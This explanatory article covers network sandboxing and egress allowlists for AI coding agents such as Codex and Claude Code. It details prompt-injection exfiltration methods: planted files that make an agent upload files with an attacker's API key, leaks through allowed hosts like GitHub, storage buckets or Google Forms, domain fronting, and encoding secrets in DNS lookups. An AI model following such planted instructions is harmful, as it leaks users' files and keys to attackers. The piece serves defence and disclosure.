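Blocking network access is simple and strict, but much programming work needs the network at some point, if only to install a package. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex asks the user before it runs a command that needs network access, and the user can also turn access on for all sandboxed commands. Turning it on without a proxy lets a command connect anywhere, even if the user only wants it to reach one package server.

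On 23 January 2026, OpenAI added a local proxy to Codex's source code. The first version of OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* (2026) handled unencrypted HTTP requests and CONNECT tunnels, and checked hosts against an allowlist and a denylist. If the allowlist was empty, the proxy blocked everything. It answered blocked requests with HTTP status 403 (forbidden) and a header giving the reason, such as the host being missing from the allowlist or present on the denylist.

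The January code was a separate component, which OpenAI mostly built into Codex's sandbox in February. OpenAI's *Commit graph*, a dated list of changes to the proxy, shows that by 10 February Codex was setting the proxy variables for its commands and generating Seatbelt rules that sent traffic to the proxy. If the variables contained a malformed address, the rules kept the network closed. SOCKS5 support was on by default from the same day.

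The Linux version followed on 21 February. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, each command runs in its own network namespace. A relay inside the namespace accepts TCP connections and forwards them through a Unix socket to a second relay outside, which passes them to the proxy's TCP port. Once both relays are running, a seccomp filter stops the user's command from creating Unix sockets, so the command cannot use one to reach Docker or another local service. If Codex finds no valid proxy address, it stops instead of falling back to a direct connection.

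OpenAI's January proxy had a "limited" mode meant to allow only requests that read data, by restricting the HTTP method to GET, HEAD or OPTIONS. The proxy could enforce this for unencrypted requests but could not read the method inside a CONNECT tunnel, so the limit did not cover most web traffic. On 24 February, OpenAI made limited mode refuse such tunnels unless the proxy could decrypt them. On 5 March, it removed the proxy's administration interface, which ran on a second port and let a local program change the mode without a password.

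When the proxy refuses a connection, Codex has to distinguish a host that nobody has decided about, which may call for an approval prompt, from one that the user has banned. At first, it often had to infer this from the wording of an error message, and it sometimes got it wrong. In mid-February, OpenAI replaced the wording with structured data.

Codex then began to record each approval for a specific host, protocol and port. If three commands request `a.com`, `b.com` and `a.com` again, all on port 443, the user gets two prompts, and the third command waits for the user's answer to the first prompt. A request to `a.com` on port 80 needs another approval. Each approval is narrower than an entry without a port in Claude Code's list, so the user sometimes gets an extra prompt.

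### Network access and the proxy are separate switches

In Codex, one setting decides whether commands have any network access, and another decides whether the proxy limits that access. The second does not turn on the first. OpenAI's documentation describes three combinations:

| Network access for commands | Proxy | What a command can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Nothing; the proxy setting has no effect |
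| On | Off | Any destination, through a direct connection |
| On | On | Destinations that the proxy's rules allow |

Users can easily end up with the combination in the middle row by accident, because the proxy is off by default. A user whose package install has failed may change the network setting to `true` and see the install succeed, with no sign that the command could have connected to any server on the internet.

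OpenAI has since introduced permission profiles, which combine the sandbox's file and network rules under one name. They were still in beta in mid-2026. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a profile that turns on the network gets full network access by default, and most profiles should also include domain rules. Users can therefore still allow more network access than they intend.

Companies can set network rules for all their staff. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, an administrator's rules can start the proxy even if the user has not switched it on, but they do not grant network access where the sandbox keeps it off. The administrator can also prevent users from adding hosts to the company's allowed list.

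### How Codex matches a hostname

Codex has four kinds of host pattern:

- `example.com` matches only that name.
- `*.example.com` matches subdomains such as `api.example.com`, but not `example.com` itself.
- `**.example.com` matches both.
- `*` matches any public host.

A rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it, even if the allowing rule is more specific. If a user allows `**.example.com` and denies `ads.example.com`, commands can reach the whole domain except the advertising server. If the user has already approved a kind of command, Codex can let such a command reach an unlisted host, but not one that is explicitly denied.

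The two wildcard forms avoid the confusion over subdomains found in proxy exclusion lists, but users can still get a rule wrong. For example, Python's package installer, pip, reads its package index from `pypi.org`, so allowing only `*.pypi.org` would block pip.

On 6 March 2026, OpenAI made the proxy reject `*` on its own as a pattern. It later allowed the pattern again, but only in allow rules. The documentation now advises users to treat such a rule as broad network access, although the denied list and the default block on private and local addresses still apply.

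OpenAI (2026) published part of its own configuration in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. The company allows its own domains and a Microsoft login server, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. It presumably blocks pastebin.com because anyone can post text there. Since unlisted domains already require approval, the block would matter most when someone would otherwise have approved access.

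### One package install through the proxy

Suppose a developer using Claude Code on Linux has allowed only `pypi.org` and asks Claude to install a Python package. PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, keeps its index on `pypi.org` and the package files on `files.pythonhosted.org`, so the installation needs access to both domains. The sample rules in Docker's *Policies*, the documentation for another agent sandbox, list `files.pythonhosted.org` separately for this reason.

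The install then goes as follows:

1. Claude Code starts pip in a network namespace with no route out. It sets `HTTPS_PROXY` to the address of the relay inside the namespace.
2. pip reads the variable and connects to the relay. It does not look up `pypi.org` itself, because the proxy will do that.
3. pip sends a CONNECT request for `pypi.org:443`. The relay passes it through the Unix socket to the proxy.
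4. The proxy finds `pypi.org` in the allowed list, looks up its address, opens a connection and returns a success code.
5. pip sets up TLS with the server through the tunnel and downloads the index entry for the package. The entry contains links to files on `files.pythonhosted.org`.
6. pip sends a second CONNECT request, for `files.pythonhosted.org:443`. The proxy finds no match.
7. Claude Code asks the developer about the host while the connection waits. If the developer says yes, the proxy opens the tunnel and the download proceeds.
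8. If the developer says no, or has set `strictAllowlist`, the proxy returns a 403 response. pip reports that it could not connect, and Claude Code adds the name of the refused host to the command's result.

On macOS, the Seatbelt rule replaces the namespace and the relay, and the rest is the same. Codex works similarly when both network access and the proxy are on. Its HTTP proxy listens on port 3128 of the user's machine by default.

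The proxy cannot determine that the two hosts belong to one service. Only one is listed, so a legitimate install fails until somebody adds the other. The developer who gets the prompt has to know what `files.pythonhosted.org` is, or guess from the name. Allowed lists tend to grow this way, as people add one plausible hostname at a time, usually while waiting for a build to finish.

A package can also contain a build script, which runs during installation with the same access as pip. If a hostile script ignores the proxy variables and tries to connect directly to its author's server, the connection fails because the namespace has no route. If it uses the proxy, it has to name the server, which the proxy handles like any other unlisted host. Running inside a trusted tool doesn't exempt the script from these restrictions, because the sandbox covers every process the command starts.

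### Programs that stop working

Blocking every route except the proxy also blocks legitimate programs that don't support proxies. In Claude Code's sandbox, tools such as curl, the JavaScript package manager npm, and git over HTTPS work once the user has allowed their hosts. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` fail even when the host is allowed, because they open their own connections instead of using the proxy.

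A tool that uses the proxy gets a 403 response or triggers a prompt when its host is missing from the allowlist. A tool that doesn't use the proxy reports an unreachable network or a failed name lookup, which looks like a broken internet connection. Adding the host to the allowlist doesn't fix this second error, because the tool still isn't connecting through the proxy.

Traffic that doesn't run over TCP cannot leave Claude Code's sandbox. This includes UDP, `ping`, and HTTP/3, which runs over a UDP-based protocol called QUIC. Losing HTTP/3 should rarely matter, since clients that support it can usually fall back to an older version of HTTP over TCP. Codex's proxy accepts UDP through SOCKS5 by default, but only programs that support this feature can use it.

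Some failures depend on the platform. Claude Code sends git's SSH connections through its proxy, which works on Linux once the user allows the host on port 22. On macOS it fails because the tunnel cannot authenticate to the proxy, so the user has to switch the repository to HTTPS or run git outside the sandbox. Several tools written in Go, including GitHub's command-line program, may fail to verify TLS certificates under Seatbelt. Docker does not work in the sandbox on any platform.

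Codex has had similar trouble. An April 2026 change to OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* addressed two problems. The DNS query tool `dig` opened its local socket in a way that the macOS rules did not permit, and some `NO_PROXY` entries made programs look up internal hostnames themselves instead of leaving this to the proxy.

If a tool cannot use the proxy, Anthropic suggests running it outside the sandbox with the `excludedCommands` setting. A database client may need only one host and one port, but excluding it gives it the user's full access to files and the network. If an excluded command runs a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then have it run with that access. Anthropic recommends reviewing such a script on each run, which brings back the permission prompt for these commands.

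Claude Code limits what an exclusion covers. When Claude chains several commands, the chain runs outside the sandbox only if every command matches an excluded pattern. Claude Code also checks only the text of the command, so excluding Docker does not exempt a build script that calls it.

### Traffic that never reaches the proxy

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's other network requests do not go through the proxy. The WebFetch tool, which retrieves web pages, has its own permission rules, so restricting shell commands to `pypi.org` does not limit the pages WebFetch can request. The WebSearch tool and the tools that read and edit files also run outside the sandbox.

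When a user lets WebFetch visit a domain, Claude Code also opens that domain to sandboxed commands. Letting Claude read a site's documentation therefore lets any sandboxed command send data to that site. The domain list in the sandbox settings, however, has no effect on WebFetch.

Claude Code also starts helper programs that run with the user's full access, such as hooks and local MCP servers. A local MCP server is a program on the user's machine that gives the agent extra tools through a standard interface called the Model Context Protocol. A local MCP server for a company's database, for example, can open any network connection. Commands that the user has excluded also bypass the proxy. In most sessions, commands that the user types directly into Claude Code bypass it too.

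Codex has similar gaps. Its permission profiles apply to commands on the user's machine, while MCP servers, connections to outside apps, browser control and actions that the user has approved outside the sandbox have separate controls. By default, Codex's web search uses a stored index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces exposure because the agent sends no request to the site, although the stored text could still contain planted instructions.

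To bring everything under one boundary, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's sandbox-runtime package. Helper programs then have the same limits as shell commands. The user has to allow every host that Claude Code itself needs, including Anthropic's servers, so the outer allowlist is longer than one for a single package install.

The set of things outside the sandbox has kept growing. In 2026, Claude Code gained mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside the program. Any process that a mod starts runs outside the sandbox by default. According to Anthropic's release notes for 9 November 2026, Claude Code no longer asks the user before turning on mods that Claude wrote in the automatic and `bypassPermissions` modes, even if an administrator has disabled unsandboxed commands or locked the domain list. An agent manipulated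 by planted text could therefore write a mod that starts a process outside the proxy's reach, and neither setting would prevent it. Rules that deny particular tools still apply to a mod's tool calls.

Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* first recorded version 2.1.333 on 1 December. That version added a `sandbox` option to the interface mods use to run processes. Version 2.1.335, recorded two days later, included a fix for sandboxed git on macOS, which had been failing on every HTTPS host if a certificate file contained blank lines.

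## From late 2025: data leaves through hosts that are on the list

A proxy that checks hostnames can work as designed and still pass a user's files to an attacker. A hostname identifies the service that receives the data but not the account, and anyone may be able to open an account on that service. In the earlier upload to `storage.example.com`, only the path determined whether the files went to the user's team or to a stranger, and the path was encrypted. On other services, a key inside the request determines which account receives the data, and the key is encrypted too.

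Some products' rules cannot specify a URL path. Network rules in Cursor, another coding agent, match only a domain or an IP address, according to its *sandbox.json reference*. A user can allow a storage company's hostname but cannot limit the agent to one folder there.

An attacker can therefore open an account with a service already on the list and plant instructions where the agent will read them, along with whatever it needs to upload data to that account. This requires no break-in at the service and no fault in the proxy.

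### Anthropic's API as a way out of Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, and a proxy checks the machine's traffic against an allowlist. The list included `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork needs Anthropic's API.

In Anthropic's account, the attack starts with a malicious file in the folder that the user has shared with Cowork. The file contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a secret string that identifies the account a request belongs to. Claude follows the instructions, reads other files in the folder and uses the attacker's key to upload them through Anthropic's Files API. The proxy allows the upload because the API's hostname is on its list, and the files arrive in the attacker's account.

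Anthropic writes both that the sandbox "worked perfectly" and that its custom proxy was the part that failed. The two statements are compatible, since the proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad. The virtual machine kept Claude away from the rest of the user's computer, but Claude needed the files in the shared folder for its work.

#### The first reports

Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same problem before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes it in the claude.ai chat product, which had recently begun to let Claude's code make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", also allowed requests to `api.anthropic.com`. A user who read only the label could reasonably have assumed that Claude's code had no general-purpose place to upload files. Rehberger found that an attacker could take up to 30 megabytes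 at a time.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying the problem was a model safety issue and not a security vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that the company reversed this position after Rehberger published the findings. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error.

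The classification affects where a company looks for a fix. If the problem lies in the model, the natural fix is to train it to refuse. Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts, but he eventually found a version that it accepted. Later models resist planted instructions better, though not completely. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. An attacker who can keep trying therefore has a better chance of getting through, but a limit on the destination account would stop the upload even if the model accepted the instructions.

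Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same kind of upload from the product. PromptArmor, which looks for security problems in AI products, demonstrated it with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and separately with the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5. Cowork did not ask the user to approve the upload. Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) drew attention to the report on 14 January, eleven weeks after Rehberger first told Anthropic about the problem. Two days later, Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

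#### The fix

Anthropic could not remove its API from the list, so it added a second proxy that intercepts traffic to the API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to the virtual machine for its session, so it rejects requests that carry an attacker's key. In October, Rehberger had similarly proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

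The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Without this rule, a request with a valid token could make the API contact an outside address, and the virtual machine's allowlist would not apply because the connection would come from Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic put the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its own servers cannot tell whether a request came from Cowork or from any other customer's program. Only the virtual machine has that information. If the agent gained full control of the machine, however, the proxy may not survive, whereas Anthropic notes that limits enforced outside the machine's kernel would.

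Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now describes it as a "capability grant". The company had allowed `api.anthropic.com` so that Cowork could reach the model, but this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Likewise, a user who allows any host for one purpose also allows everything else that a program can do there.

### What a stranger can receive at an allowed host

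A company's reputation is a poor guide to whether its hostnames are safe to allow. GitHub, Amazon and Google are well-run companies, but they all let the public store or publish data. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) suggests asking instead whether an attacker could have the agent send data to an account or location the attacker controls.

#### Code forges and shared hosting

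Code forges such as GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket host source code and let users publish their own. An agent needs to download code from them, but planted instructions could make it put private data in a public repository, where the attacker can read it. PromptArmor also warns that an attacker can publish new instructions on GitHub for a compromised agent to fetch, and so direct it for as long as the session lasts.

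Companies allow `docs.google.com` so that an agent can read their documents, but the same hostname serves Google Forms. A link to a form can contain prefilled answers, so a request that appears only to open a page can send data to the form's owner.

#### Storage and other services with customer accounts

Cloud storage companies keep files in buckets, named containers that belong to particular customers. Some bucket URLs use a hostname shared by all customers and put the bucket's name in the path. Others put the bucket's name in the hostname, as in `reports.storage.example.com`, so an allowlist can admit one customer's bucket and leave out the rest.

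A wildcard removes this advantage. A developer who needs one bucket on Amazon's S3 storage service may allow `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers every other customer's bucket too. PromptArmor gives the same warning about Microsoft's Azure, where anyone can rent a virtual machine and give it a name under `cloudapp.azure.com`. A wildcard for that domain therefore allows requests to servers run by attackers, who can see every request their servers receive.

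Monitoring services such as Sentry and Datadog also belong here, although developers may not think of them as storage. They collect error reports and logs from other people's programs. Each customer has keys that direct data to their account, so data sent with an outsider's key goes to the outsider's account.

#### Package registries

Package registries let users upload software as well as download it. Anyone with a free account can publish on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, so an attacker could manipulate an agent into publishing private data as a package.

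Some registries use separate hosts for downloads and uploads. pip needs two hosts to install packages from PyPI, but PyPI receives new packages at a third, `upload.pypi.org`, so an allowlist can permit Python downloads without permitting package uploads. npm uses `registry.npmjs.org` for both, so a hostname rule cannot allow downloads while blocking uploads.

#### Services that fetch or forward

Some services contact other hosts at a client's request. Anthropic's API can do this through the server-side fetching that Cowork now blocks. Another example is `proxy.golang.org`, from which tools for the Go programming language download code. When it has no stored copy of a package, it fetches one from the location given in the package's name. A request that began inside the sandbox can thus reach a server that the sandbox isn't allowed to contact.

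Webhooks are addresses that accept automated messages and can pass data to a chat channel or another program. Reverse-tunnel services give a private computer a public address and forward whatever arrives there. In a separate guide to deploying agents, Anthropic warns developers who give an agent broad credentials for an allowed domain to make sure the agent cannot use that domain to trigger other network requests.

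### A default list, entry by entry

Unlike the local sandbox, Claude Code's cloud version comes with a long allowlist. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages. The default network setting, "Trusted", allows about 200 hostnames and wildcard patterns, covering package registries, code forges, cloud platforms and development tools.

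Anthropic groups the entries by purpose. Sorting them by what an outsider could receive gives a different picture.

| What the host offers | Examples from the Trusted list | What someone with an outside account could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `bitbucket.org`, `dev.azure.com` | Files, comments or whole repositories, subject to the special limits on GitHub traffic described below |
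| Cloud storage and rented servers | `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com`, `storage.googleapis.com` | Files in a bucket; on Amazon, also any request to a rented server |
| Monitoring | `*.sentry.io`, `*.datadoghq.com`, `api.honeycomb.io` | Logs and error reports containing any text |
| Package and container registries | `registry.npmjs.org`, `rubygems.org`, `crates.io`, `test.pypi.org`, `registry-1.docker.io` | A published package or container image |
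| An AI model service | `api.anthropic.com` | Uploaded files, unless another control checks the account |
| Fetching on request | `proxy.golang.org` | A request from the service to an outside host |
| Mainly downloads | `files.pythonhosted.org`, `static.crates.io`, `archive.ubuntu.com`, `download.docker.com` | No ordinary way to upload files |

The list omits `upload.pypi.org`, the real registry's upload address, but includes `test.pypi.org`, a copy of PyPI where developers practice publishing packages. Unlike `pypi.org`, `test.pypi.org` accepts uploads at its own hostname.

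Anthropic restricts GitHub traffic beyond the hostname allowlist. It sends GitHub operations through a dedicated proxy, which lets the agent push code only to the session's current branch. GitHub API requests reach only repositories attached to the session. An agent therefore cannot simply push the user's code to a stranger's repository. Anthropic describes no equivalent for GitLab or Bitbucket.

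All outgoing internet traffic from these sessions also passes through a security proxy that filters content and limits the rate of requests. The proxy may catch some uploads, but Anthropic gives no details of what the filter looks for.

The Trusted list is broad partly because it has to suit every customer, so a developer working in Python also gets the Ruby, Rust and Haskell registries. Users can choose "Custom" and write their own list, with or without the default entries. They can also choose "None", but then package installation fails, and Claude Code can still connect to Anthropic's API.

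The risk from a long list also depends on what the sandbox contains. A cloud session starts with a fresh copy of the project and none of the other files on the user's machine. An attacker could take the code and any secrets stored in the environment's settings, but not the user's photographs or private keys. Copying the Trusted list into the local settings would expose much more, because local commands have wide read access by default.

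#### A different choice in Claude Science

Anthropic made almost the opposite decision about cloud storage in Claude Science, its application for researchers. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, Claude's analysis code runs in a sandbox with a local filtering proxy, a default allowlist and a blocklist that nobody can turn off. The blocklist covers anonymous file-upload and paste sites, webhooks that accept data without an account, reverse-tunnel services and storage addresses that put the bucket's name in the path.

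This blocklist includes `storage.googleapis.com`, which the Trusted list allows by name, and `s3.amazonaws.com`, which it allows through a wildcard. A researcher who needs a particular bucket can add it to the Claude Science list by using the address with the bucket's name in the hostname, since that name is the only part of a storage hostname that can distinguish between customers.

The package hosts in Claude Science are a weaker point. Users can turn off the groups of research databases, but not the package group, which includes `registry.npmjs.org`, `*.github.com` and `*.pypi.org`. The last pattern matches PyPI's upload address and its practice site. The blocklist removes many services that accept data without an account, but an attacker who registers for a free account can still use several others.

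#### Other companies' presets

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar "Common dependencies" list for the cloud version of Codex, with about 70 entries. The list applies only after a user turns on internet access. Its entries probably cover subdomains, since npm's packages come from `registry.npmjs.org` and the list includes `npmjs.org` but not that subdomain. If so, the `google.com` entry allows access to Google Forms, and the `azure.com` entry allows access to virtual machines that any Azure customer can rent.

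Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, allows many of the same hosts in its "Common dependencies" setting and adds `amazonaws.com`. The "Balanced" preset in Docker's *Local policy* covers model providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. Since version 0.35.0 it has also allowed `*.blob.core.windows.net`, where each Azure customer's file storage has its own hostname. Docker cannot know which hostnames belong to a particular user, so a preset that supports Azure storage must either allow them all or leave the choice to the user.

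Examples in documentation can also spread broad rules. Cursor denies all hosts by default, but its sample settings for a web project allow `*.googleapis.com` so that the agent can use Google's cloud services. A developer who copies the sample also permits uploads to other customers' Google Cloud storage. GitHub turns on a recommended allowlist by default for its Copilot coding agent and presents the limit on internet access as a way to manage the risk of exfiltration. That wording is more accurate than a label such as "Trusted", which could lead users to think that data sent to those hosts is safe.

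### When the hidden name differs from the checked one

In the cases so far, the program connects to the service that the user approved. With domain fronting, a client can reach a different site by showing the filter an approved name and putting the other site's name inside the encrypted request. This depends on content delivery networks, which serve many customers' websites from shared machines. If the approved site and the attacker's site use the same network, the connection reaches a machine that can serve both. That machine decrypts the request, reads the attacker's domain in the Host header and may pass the request to that site.

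In Claude Code's documentation, Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. The built-in proxy relies on the hostname the client supplies, so a sandboxed command may use domain fronting or a similar trick to reach a host the user never allowed. Anthropic also warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can enable data exfiltration, and it makes users responsible for allowing only domains they trust. For stronger guarantees, it recommends a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

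Several large networks have restricted fronting. In April 2018, Amazon announced a check in its CloudFront network to ensure that a connection's certificate and the request sent through that connection belong to the same customer. Fronting through Google's network stopped working the same month. Microsoft began to block fronting for new customers of its Azure content network in November 2022 and for existing ones in January 2024. These measures make fronting much harder, but a developer who adds a hostname to an allowlist usually has no easy way to find out which network serves it or what that network checks.

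The networks' checks also cover only part of the problem for a coding agent. They compare the name in the TLS handshake (SNI) with the name in the request's Host header. The hostname that the client gave to the local proxy is in neither message, so the networks cannot check it. The proxy has to compare that hostname with the SNI itself. It can usually do this without decrypting traffic, because SNI is normally readable, but it cannot detect a mismatch between SNI and the Host header without decryption.

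For a user with a long default list, fronting is probably a less pressing concern than an attacker's account on an approved host. Fronting requires a site on the same network as an approved host, and that network has to let the mismatch through. Opening a free account at a code-hosting site or storage company already on the list is easier and works on any network.

### What a short list still prevents

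Even an imperfect list blocks nearly every possible destination. A strict list would have blocked the outside server in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise. PromptArmor thinks exfiltration will probably fail when the agent cannot reach a domain the attacker controls.

To get around the list, an attacker has to work out which hosts are on it, open an account at one of them and give the agent a way to use that account. The first step is easy when the list is a published default and harder when it is a short list that a team wrote for one project. The service's operator can also investigate the account and close it.

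The length of an allowlist matters less than what its hosts accept. A Python project may need only `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, neither of which takes package uploads. Many Linux package mirrors let the public download files but not upload them. A compromised agent could still hide data in the address of a file it requests, but the data would go to the mirror's operator. An outside attacker would need some other way to read the operator's records.

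For tasks that need a host with both downloads and uploads, OpenAI lets users of the cloud version restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, as limited mode does in the local proxy. This blocks the usual ways of publishing a package or uploading a file. But a GET request can still carry data in its URL, as a pre-filled form link does, and an attacker who can see the requested URLs, for example by renting the server that receives them, can read that data. The restriction therefore works best with an allowlist that excludes hosts where strangers run their own servers.

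Some work needs no network once the software is installed. In OpenAI's cloud version, the setup scripts that install a project's packages have full internet access, and the agent then starts with access off unless the user has turned it on. With access off, the agent's commands cannot reach any host, so an instruction planted in a file cannot make them upload anything. But a malicious package can run its own code during setup, when no allowlist applies, and could send out the project's source code before the agent starts.

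## Early 2026: DNS lookups as a way out, and the gap between checking a name and connecting

An allowlist applies to connections, but a program can send data out without making a connection. If anything outside the sandbox looks up hostnames for the program, the program can put the data in a hostname.

Suppose an attacker owns `attacker.example` and runs the domain's DNS server. A hijacked command looks up a name that begins with part of the user's secret key and ends in `attacker.example`. Nobody has requested that name before, so the resolver has no stored answer and passes the query to the attacker's server. The server records the name, which gives the attacker that part of the key. The server can reply with any address or an error, because the command doesn't need to connect.

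Blocking the sandbox's direct connections does not stop data from leaving through DNS lookups, because the resolver sends the queries for the sandbox. Replies can also carry data, so an attacker can use them to send instructions to a program inside the sandbox.

### What fits in a hostname

RFC 1035, the 1987 standard that defines the format of DNS messages, limits each label (the text between two dots) to 63 bytes and the whole name to 255 bytes, including a length byte for each label and a zero byte at the end. Hostnames ordinarily contain only letters, digits and hyphens, and DNS ignores case. That leaves 37 symbols, or about five bits of data per character.

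A 32-byte key contains 256 bits, so it needs 52 characters. These fit in a single label, so one lookup can send the key.

A 3-kilobyte file (3,072 bytes) needs 4,916 characters. Each name has room for about 230 characters of data after `attacker.example` and a short part number are included, so the file takes 22 lookups. A sender that fills only one label per lookup needs about 80. Neither number would stand out on most networks, since loading a news page with material from dozens of hosts can cause as many lookups.

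DNS is poorly suited to stealing a whole project. The 30 megabytes that Johann Rehberger could send in a single upload through Anthropic's API would take about 209,000 lookups. But DNS works well for stealing a password or key. A key needs only one lookup, so a monitor that flags only unusual numbers of queries would miss it.

### Who looks up the name

If a sandboxed command can send packets to an outside resolver, it can look up any name. Blocking those packets doesn't prevent this if the command can still reach a resolver on the user's machine, which will forward the query.

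Docker's agent sandbox had the second problem. It applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to DNS, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. Its built-in DNS server passed every name to the machine's resolver without checking it against the list. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039*, the official record of the flaw, lists versions from 0.13.0 up to but not including 0.33.0 as affected.

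A safer design leaves DNS lookups to the proxy, which looks up a name only after finding it on the allowlist. The order matters because a proxy that looks up a name and then refuses the connection has already sent out any data the name contained. Anthropic documents this allowlist-first order for Claude Code. OpenAI describes a DNS check that Codex makes before allowing a hostname, but does not specify whether Codex checks the allowlist first.

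Even with the right order, the list has to be specific. A rule that allows every public host also allows a lookup of every public name. An allowed host that offers DNS over HTTPS has much the same effect, because a command can send its lookups there. (Chromium's network service also does the lookups for its renderers, but a page may name almost any host.)

Some programs always look up a name before they connect, and they fail if the sandbox has no resolver. The company Coder handles this in httpjail, its tool for restricting a program's web traffic. In the stricter of its Linux modes, httpjail intercepts every lookup and returns the same dummy address, 6.6.6.6, so no query leaves the machine. It then redirects the program's web connection to a proxy, which applies the rules.

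### Why Linux closes the channel and macOS may not

On Linux, a command in Claude Code's empty network namespace has no route to an outside resolver. It also cannot reach the small resolver that many Linux machines run at a local address, because the namespace has its own localhost. A program that tries to do its own lookup gets an error such as "Temporary failure in name resolution".

A name service that listens on a Unix socket could still reopen the channel, which is another reason to install Claude Code's optional seccomp filter.

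On macOS, the Seatbelt rules determine whether a sandboxed program can look up outside names. Programs usually send lookups to mDNSResponder, a system service, through a Unix socket. If the rules allow access to that socket, the service will look up outside names as well as local ones.

A sandbox may allow DNS lookups for a sensible reason. In Lix, a package manager that builds software in a sandbox, the macOS rules open the mDNSResponder socket when a build may use local networking. According to a comment in the rules, even `localhost` needs a lookup, and many tests rely on it. People who turn on this option are probably thinking of a test server rather than DNS.

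Codex has a comparable exception. The April 2026 change that made `dig` work on macOS also lets commands query outside servers directly on port 53, the usual DNS port, if the user has turned on `allow_local_binding`, which is off by default. OpenAI limited the exception to that port, but commands can still use it to send data out through DNS queries.

| Who looks up the name | Example | What happens to a lookup for an unlisted name |
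|---|---|---|
| An outside resolver that the command contacts directly | Codex on macOS with `allow_local_binding` on, after the April 2026 change | The query leaves |
| A resolver on the machine that the command can still reach | Docker's sandbox before version 0.33.0 | The resolver forwards the query |
| The proxy, after checking the name | Claude Code's built-in proxy | Nobody looks up the name |
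| A substitute resolver inside the sandbox | httpjail in its stricter Linux mode | The program gets a dummy address, and no query leaves |

### Claude Code's list of harmless commands

The oldest of three well-documented cases predates Claude Code's sandbox. In May 2025, Claude Code asked the user before running most shell commands, but it ran those on a built-in list without asking. The list included `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`, all of which look up hostnames. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, text planted in a source file could make Claude take an access key from the project and use one of these tools to look up a hostname containing the key, all without asking for approval.

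Claude did refuse direct requests for the secret, and it would not contact domains that security testers commonly use. When Rehberger switched to an ordinary domain, Claude went ahead. It had evidently refused the earlier domains because it recognised their names, and a real attacker would be unlikely to use a name it recognised.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested that Anthropic remove the four tools from the list. Anthropic fixed it on 6 June in version 1.0.4. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates it 7.1 out of 10. Anthropic has since forced users of versions older than 1.0.24 to update.

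The list sorted commands by what they do to the user's machine, and by that test `ping` is harmless because it changes no files. The harm came from the hostname, where the attacker could put anything. In the Linux sandbox that Anthropic released later that year, none of the four tools would be able to reach an outside resolver, even if the user had approved them. Users who have not turned on the sandbox still depend on the approval rules.

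### Local binding in sandbox-runtime

In early 2026, m-hodges reported in *Security Vulnerability* that a command inside Anthropic's sandbox-runtime could still look up an outside domain name when `allowLocalBinding` was on. The test's list of allowed domains was empty, so the command should not have been able to reach anything on the internet. The test sent a placeholder instead of a real key, but a real key would have gone out the same way.

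As of October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code documentation warns that this macOS-only setting exposes local services and may let other machines connect to the command. The warning does not mention DNS. The documentation also rules out UDP, which carries most DNS queries, without making an exception for this setting.

It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic has closed the gap. A developer who needs local binding on macOS is safer assuming that DNS lookups can leave the sandbox, and keeping credentials where sandboxed commands cannot read them.

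### AWS Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore Code Interpreter, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool, runs code that AI agents write. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode gives the code full internet access, and VPC mode connects it to the customer's private network on AWS. AWS originally described the third, Sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access".

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that Sandbox mode blocked ordinary connections but allowed DNS lookups of any public name. The security company's researchers first showed that a query could leave the sandbox. After AWS asked for proof of two-way communication, the researchers built a working remote session that ran entirely over DNS.

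AWS took seven and a half months to close the channel:

- **1 September 2025:** BeyondTrust reports the problem, and AWS reproduces it three days later.
- **1 November:** AWS puts a first fix into service.
- **17 November:** AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and is working on a better one.
- **23 December:** AWS decides not to fix the problem and to change its documentation instead. A week later it sends the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.
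- **16 March 2026:** BeyondTrust publishes its findings.
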